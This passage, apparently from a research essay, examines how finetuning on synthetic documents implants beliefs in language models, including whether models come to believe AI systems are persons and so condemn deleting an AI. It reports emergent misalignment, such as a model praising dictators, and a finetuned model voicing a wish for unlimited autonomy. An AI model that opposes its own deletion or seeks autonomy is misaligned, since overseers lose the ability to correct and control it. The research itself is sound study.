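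A stricter kind of probe did separate most of the implanted falsehoods from truths. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and combined them with 20 claims they had not implanted. They trained a probe to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 claims, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each claim. The probe missed every falsehood about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events, but it caught most of the other falsehoods.

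That doesn't show that the model disbelieved the claims the probe flagged. Slocum and colleagues examined one such probe and found that it responded to features for hypothetical scenarios and for how ordinary a text is. The synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than normal web pages, so the probe may partly detect how the documents were written.

### Does a model believe that AI systems are persons?

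All 24 claims were factual, but "AI systems are persons" is partly normative, because calling something a person usually implies that others owe it something.

The personhood experiment, *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour*, applied eight of the behavioural tests to such a claim, including the debate and the warning about false training. The finetuned model scored high, but the scores are hard to interpret because the judge only compared each answer with the consortium's finding and its opposite. A model could do well by accepting that the consortium published the finding, without agreeing with it. Many of the questions also contained the reminder "long-horizon". The author reports no truth probes.

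A challenge is also harder to score when the belief is contested, as AI personhood is. If someone objects that many experts disagree, a model that softens its view is responding sensibly, because they do. Researchers could compare how firmly the model defends AI personhood with how firmly it defends other contested views, such as the view that insects feel pain. They could also test the belief indirectly by asking how many persons a fire at an unstaffed data centre would endanger. A model that believes AI systems are persons should at least hesitate before answering "none".

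### Models that play historical figures

The clearest evidence on the difference between holding a belief and playing a role comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* by Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026). They had models play 15 characters from the past, ten real people such as Darwin and five general types. For each character, they wrote false statements the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

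Some models only received a prompt describing the character. Others went through persona finetuning on 300 questions answered in character. A deeper method, Open Character Training, starts from a written account of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer answers in that voice to its own, then trains it on descriptions of itself written as the character.

For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues included models with emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts the best-known case, in which a model finetuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their models on bad medical advice instead.

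They scaled each truth probe so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also had each model assert one of the false statements, then either replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" or asked a further question whose answer depended on that statement. The table gives their results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
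|---|---|---|---|
| Persona finetuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona finetuning got the models to play a character. When asked who they were, they answered in character 98% of the time. But they usually retracted the character's false beliefs when challenged, often while still speaking as the character. They defended 65% of the true statements that the character would also have accepted, so they weren't just giving way to any objection.

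The comparison with emergent misalignment is less even than it looks in the table, because the figures cover different sets of statements. The 0.28 is an average over the two kinds that moved most, denials of historical atrocities and praise for people who committed them. Neutral statements hardly moved. The 56% and 82% cover all 13 kinds tested. The ordering is probably still right, because when Sturgeon and colleagues trained characters with the same recipe and amount of data as the misaligned models, the misaligned models showed larger changes in both probe scores and behaviour.

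Open Character Training is harder to classify. Judged by their behaviour, models trained this way held the character's beliefs about as firmly as the misaligned models held theirs, though their probe scores rose less than half as much. They were also 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original model to deny modern truths, which the character couldn't have known. Models that have learned a character this thoroughly may be doing more than playing a part. Nobody seems to have used the same measures to test whether models believe that AI systems are persons.

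### Why a character would cite the claim

A model that speaks like a campaigner for AI rights will state the campaigner's beliefs and oppose deletion, so a persona shift predicts both the citation and the verdict. A model that believed the claim and reasoned from it could write the same trace. Even a few steps of consistent reasoning don't distinguish the two cases, since the models with persona finetuning reasoned from their characters' false beliefs about a third of the time.

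If the model cites the belief only because it is playing a character, it should cite it less when it stops playing that character. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests this by finetuning the model on about 20,000 documents saying that Qwen3 holds a false belief, for instance about the chemistry of lipoic acid, and that the belief is false. After finetuning, the model asserted the falsehood more often when its prompt called it Qwen3 than when the prompt called it Claude or gave no name. It did so most when told to role-play Qwen3. The documents had apparently taught the model both that the claim was false and that Qwen3 would assert it.

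The effect was moderate, and it was much weaker when the falsehood could hurt the user, as with a claim that a toxic compound forms only at industrial temperatures. Reasoning before answering also slowed the effect. The model needed more than 3,000 training steps to reach the same level of false answers with a reasoning trace that it reached within 500 steps without one. The authors consider this a mostly negative result for the idea that the model is just predicting a character. They also point out that the model may treat "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to behave as the documents say Qwen3 behaves.

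Researchers could give the finetuned model several names, including that of a character with no particular interest in AI, and ask it about the old assistant under each one. Its view on whether AI systems in general are persons should not depend on who is speaking, though a claim such as "I am conscious" reasonably might. If the model neither cites the belief nor gives the stricter verdict under another name, it was probably playing a part.

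### Do truth probes measure belief?

A probe learns whatever best separates true from false statements in its training set. True statements also tend to be more coherent, familiar and plausible than false ones, so a high score might reflect any of these. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and their results illustrate it. The false statements that the characters would have accepted are no truer than other falsehoods, but they sound more plausible. They scored 0.43 after persona finetuning, which had raised them by only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above the average falsehood's score of 0.

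Sturgeon and colleagues reply that the direction in the model's activity that separates what a character would accept from what it would reject is almost perpendicular to the direction of truth. So the probe isn't simply detecting what Darwin would say, although it could still be detecting plausibility.

A better reply is that the scores predict behaviour. Models defended about 7% of statements that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above. The relationship is weak (a correlation of 0.21), but it remains when the researchers use the change in a statement's score during training instead of the score itself, so the statement's original plausibility can't explain it.

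*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* also cites causal evidence from earlier work by Marks and colleagues, in which pushing a model's activity along the probe's direction changed its judgements of what is true. The direction therefore influences what the model does, whatever the best name for it is.

Even with these safeguards, a high probe score for an implanted claim could reflect familiarity rather than belief. Training a model on thousands of documents that take AI personhood for granted will make the sentence "AI systems are persons" more familiar, whether or not the model comes to believe it. Researchers could check by training another model on the same number of documents that mention the sentence but reject it. If the probe score rises in both models, it is tracking familiarity.

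Finetuning can also shift the scores of unrelated claims. The same post reports that after training on one of three false claims, a small Llama model's average score for unrelated falsehoods rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18. A rise of that size in an implanted claim's score would therefore be little evidence that the model believes it. In a larger Llama model, the average score for unrelated truths fell instead, from 0.90 to between 0.70 and 0.83. The author attributes this to training on falsehoods, because training on two sets of ordinary conversations had no such effect. But training on a set of mathematics problems lowered the score for truths to 0.80, so a change of subject may be enough to cause the drop.

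In the larger model, the documents about cakes raised the probe's score for the false baking claim by 0.38, while the scores for beliefs that should follow from it fell by 0.02. A verdict on deletion should also follow from the implanted claim, so a high score for "AI systems are persons" wouldn't show that the belief had affected the verdict. Researchers usually train these probes on facts about topics such as cities and translations, so before relying on one for a metaphysical claim, they should check that it can distinguish statements like "dogs can feel pain" from ones like "rocks can feel pain".

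### Training a model against what it believes

If the model rejects the implanted belief, the rejection itself may change its verdicts. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted by how wrong they were. After training on the mildest mathematical errors, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the worst. The finetuned models gave wrong answers when they wrote freely, but still assigned more probability to the right ones in multiple-choice questions.

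The researchers then changed one fact at a time, using 12 recent news events for which the original model strongly favored the true outcome. They made two training sets for each false outcome. For the first, they told the model generating the answers to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the second, they gave that model a coherent story about a world where the outcome was true. They removed these prompts before finetuning, so both sets contained only ordinary questions and answers.

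A truth probe measured what remained of the original belief by comparing the true outcome with the false one after training. The further the true outcome still scored above the false one, the more misaligned the model was, with a correlation of 0.96 for the models trained on bare assertion. Training on the coherent story produced less misalignment than training on bare assertion for 11 of the 12 events. This comparison is more convincing than the correlation because it holds the false outcome fixed, although the two sets of answers also differed in wording.

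Training a model to assert a claim it does not believe is a serious confound for experiments on metaphysical beliefs. Suppose a model is confident that AI systems are not persons, and finetuning only gets it to say that they are. Being trained to say something it thinks is false could make the model broadly misaligned. It might then judge the deletion of an AI system differently, perhaps because it now favours AI systems over people, but its traces would still cite personhood.

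The risk may be smaller for synthetic documents, which resemble the coherent story, but Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test them. The risk looks greater for the GPT-4.1 experiment in *Consciousness Cluster*, because it used short answers that contradict what the model normally says about itself. But in a standard test for emergent misalignment, the finetuned model expressed a wish for unlimited autonomy in only one of ten prompt settings, so broad misalignment is not a good explanation of its new preferences. Perhaps GPT-4.1 gave its usual denial only because its developers had trained it to, in which case the finetuning didn't contradict a belief.

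Researchers should test every implanted model with misalignment questions unrelated to AI, and be wary of its moral verdicts if it does badly. Screening the training data for harmful content won't catch the problem, since a safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset.

### Controls for a persona shift

Comparison models and interventions are more informative about a persona shift than measurements of a model's activity. Researchers can extract persona vectors from that activity, which are directions that correspond to traits such as dishonesty, and measure how far training moves a model along them. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that their two kinds of false data looked alike on all eight vectors they tried, although one kind caused more misalignment. *Social Priors*, which implanted beliefs about how AI systems behave, reports that persona directions tracked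 the effects of those beliefs but did not causally explain them.

| Control | What it helps to rule out | Tried on a metaphysical belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Same style without the claim | Tone or character changed the verdict | Partly, for consciousness and personal identity |
| The claim with its moral relevance denied | The word "person" was enough | Apparently not |
| The reversed claim | Finetuning of any kind changed the verdict | Partly, for feelings and self-awareness, without moral verdicts |
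| Persona direction removed during training | The persona changed the verdict | Apparently not |

The best example of a style control is Hao and Ho's set of matched models with different identities. The toaster model and the model that denied being conscious served a similar purpose for GPT-4.1, but the personhood experiment had no comparable control.

**Denying the moral relevance.** The documents would say that AI systems are persons but that their personhood gives nobody a reason to treat them differently. They could use an argument sketched by a reader of *Consciousness Cluster*, that moral consideration is an alliance between evolved beings with their own interests, which an AI system built only to help people lacks. If a model trained on these documents condemned deletion as often as one trained only on the claim that AI systems are persons, its verdict would probably not depend on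 inferring from personhood that AI systems deserve protection. If it condemned deletion less often, the result would be harder to interpret, because the documents might have taught it directly that deletion is acceptable. The documents should therefore never discuss deletion.

Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) set a good precedent for reversed training in *When AI Says It Feels*. They rewarded five small models for answering questions such as "Do you fear death?" as a being with feelings and a sense of self would. They then repeated the training with the sign of the reward reversed, which made the models more machine-like. Comparing the two versions should cancel out the general effects of finetuning. They trained each model five times in each direction and paired runs that began from the same random values. This let them detect small effects, such as the human-like versions scoring 0.5 to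 1.9 points lower on a test of truthfulness.

Ishikawa and colleagues did not ask for moral verdicts, but they could have asked all 50 trained models the question about the old assistant. As with any pair of opposite beliefs, though, a difference in their answers could come from the two characters the models play rather than from the beliefs.

Removing a persona during training is the most direct intervention. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B read identical answers after two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious, and derived a small set of persona directions from the differences in the model's activity. Nadaf then finetuned the model on bad advice while deleting those directions from its activity at every step. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, whereas deleting the same number of random directions left them at 27.5%. About 82% of the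 shared persona directions lay outside the directions for writing style, so most of what Nadaf removed was more than tone. Deleting the persona directions only after training, while the model answered, removed about a third of the misalignment.

For the personhood claim, researchers would find the directions in the original model that separate a protective speaker from a businesslike one, remove them while finetuning on the documents, and then ask the finetuned model about deleting the old assistant. If it still condemned deletion more often than the original model did, the protective persona could not be the whole explanation.

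Condemnation could fall because the persona was deleted or because the model never learned the belief. In Nadaf's experiment, deleting the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, and its score for following the narrow training fell from 0.90 to 0. Deleting a protective persona might likewise stop a model from learning that AI systems are persons, so researchers would have to repeat the tests of belief depth before attributing the verdict to the persona.
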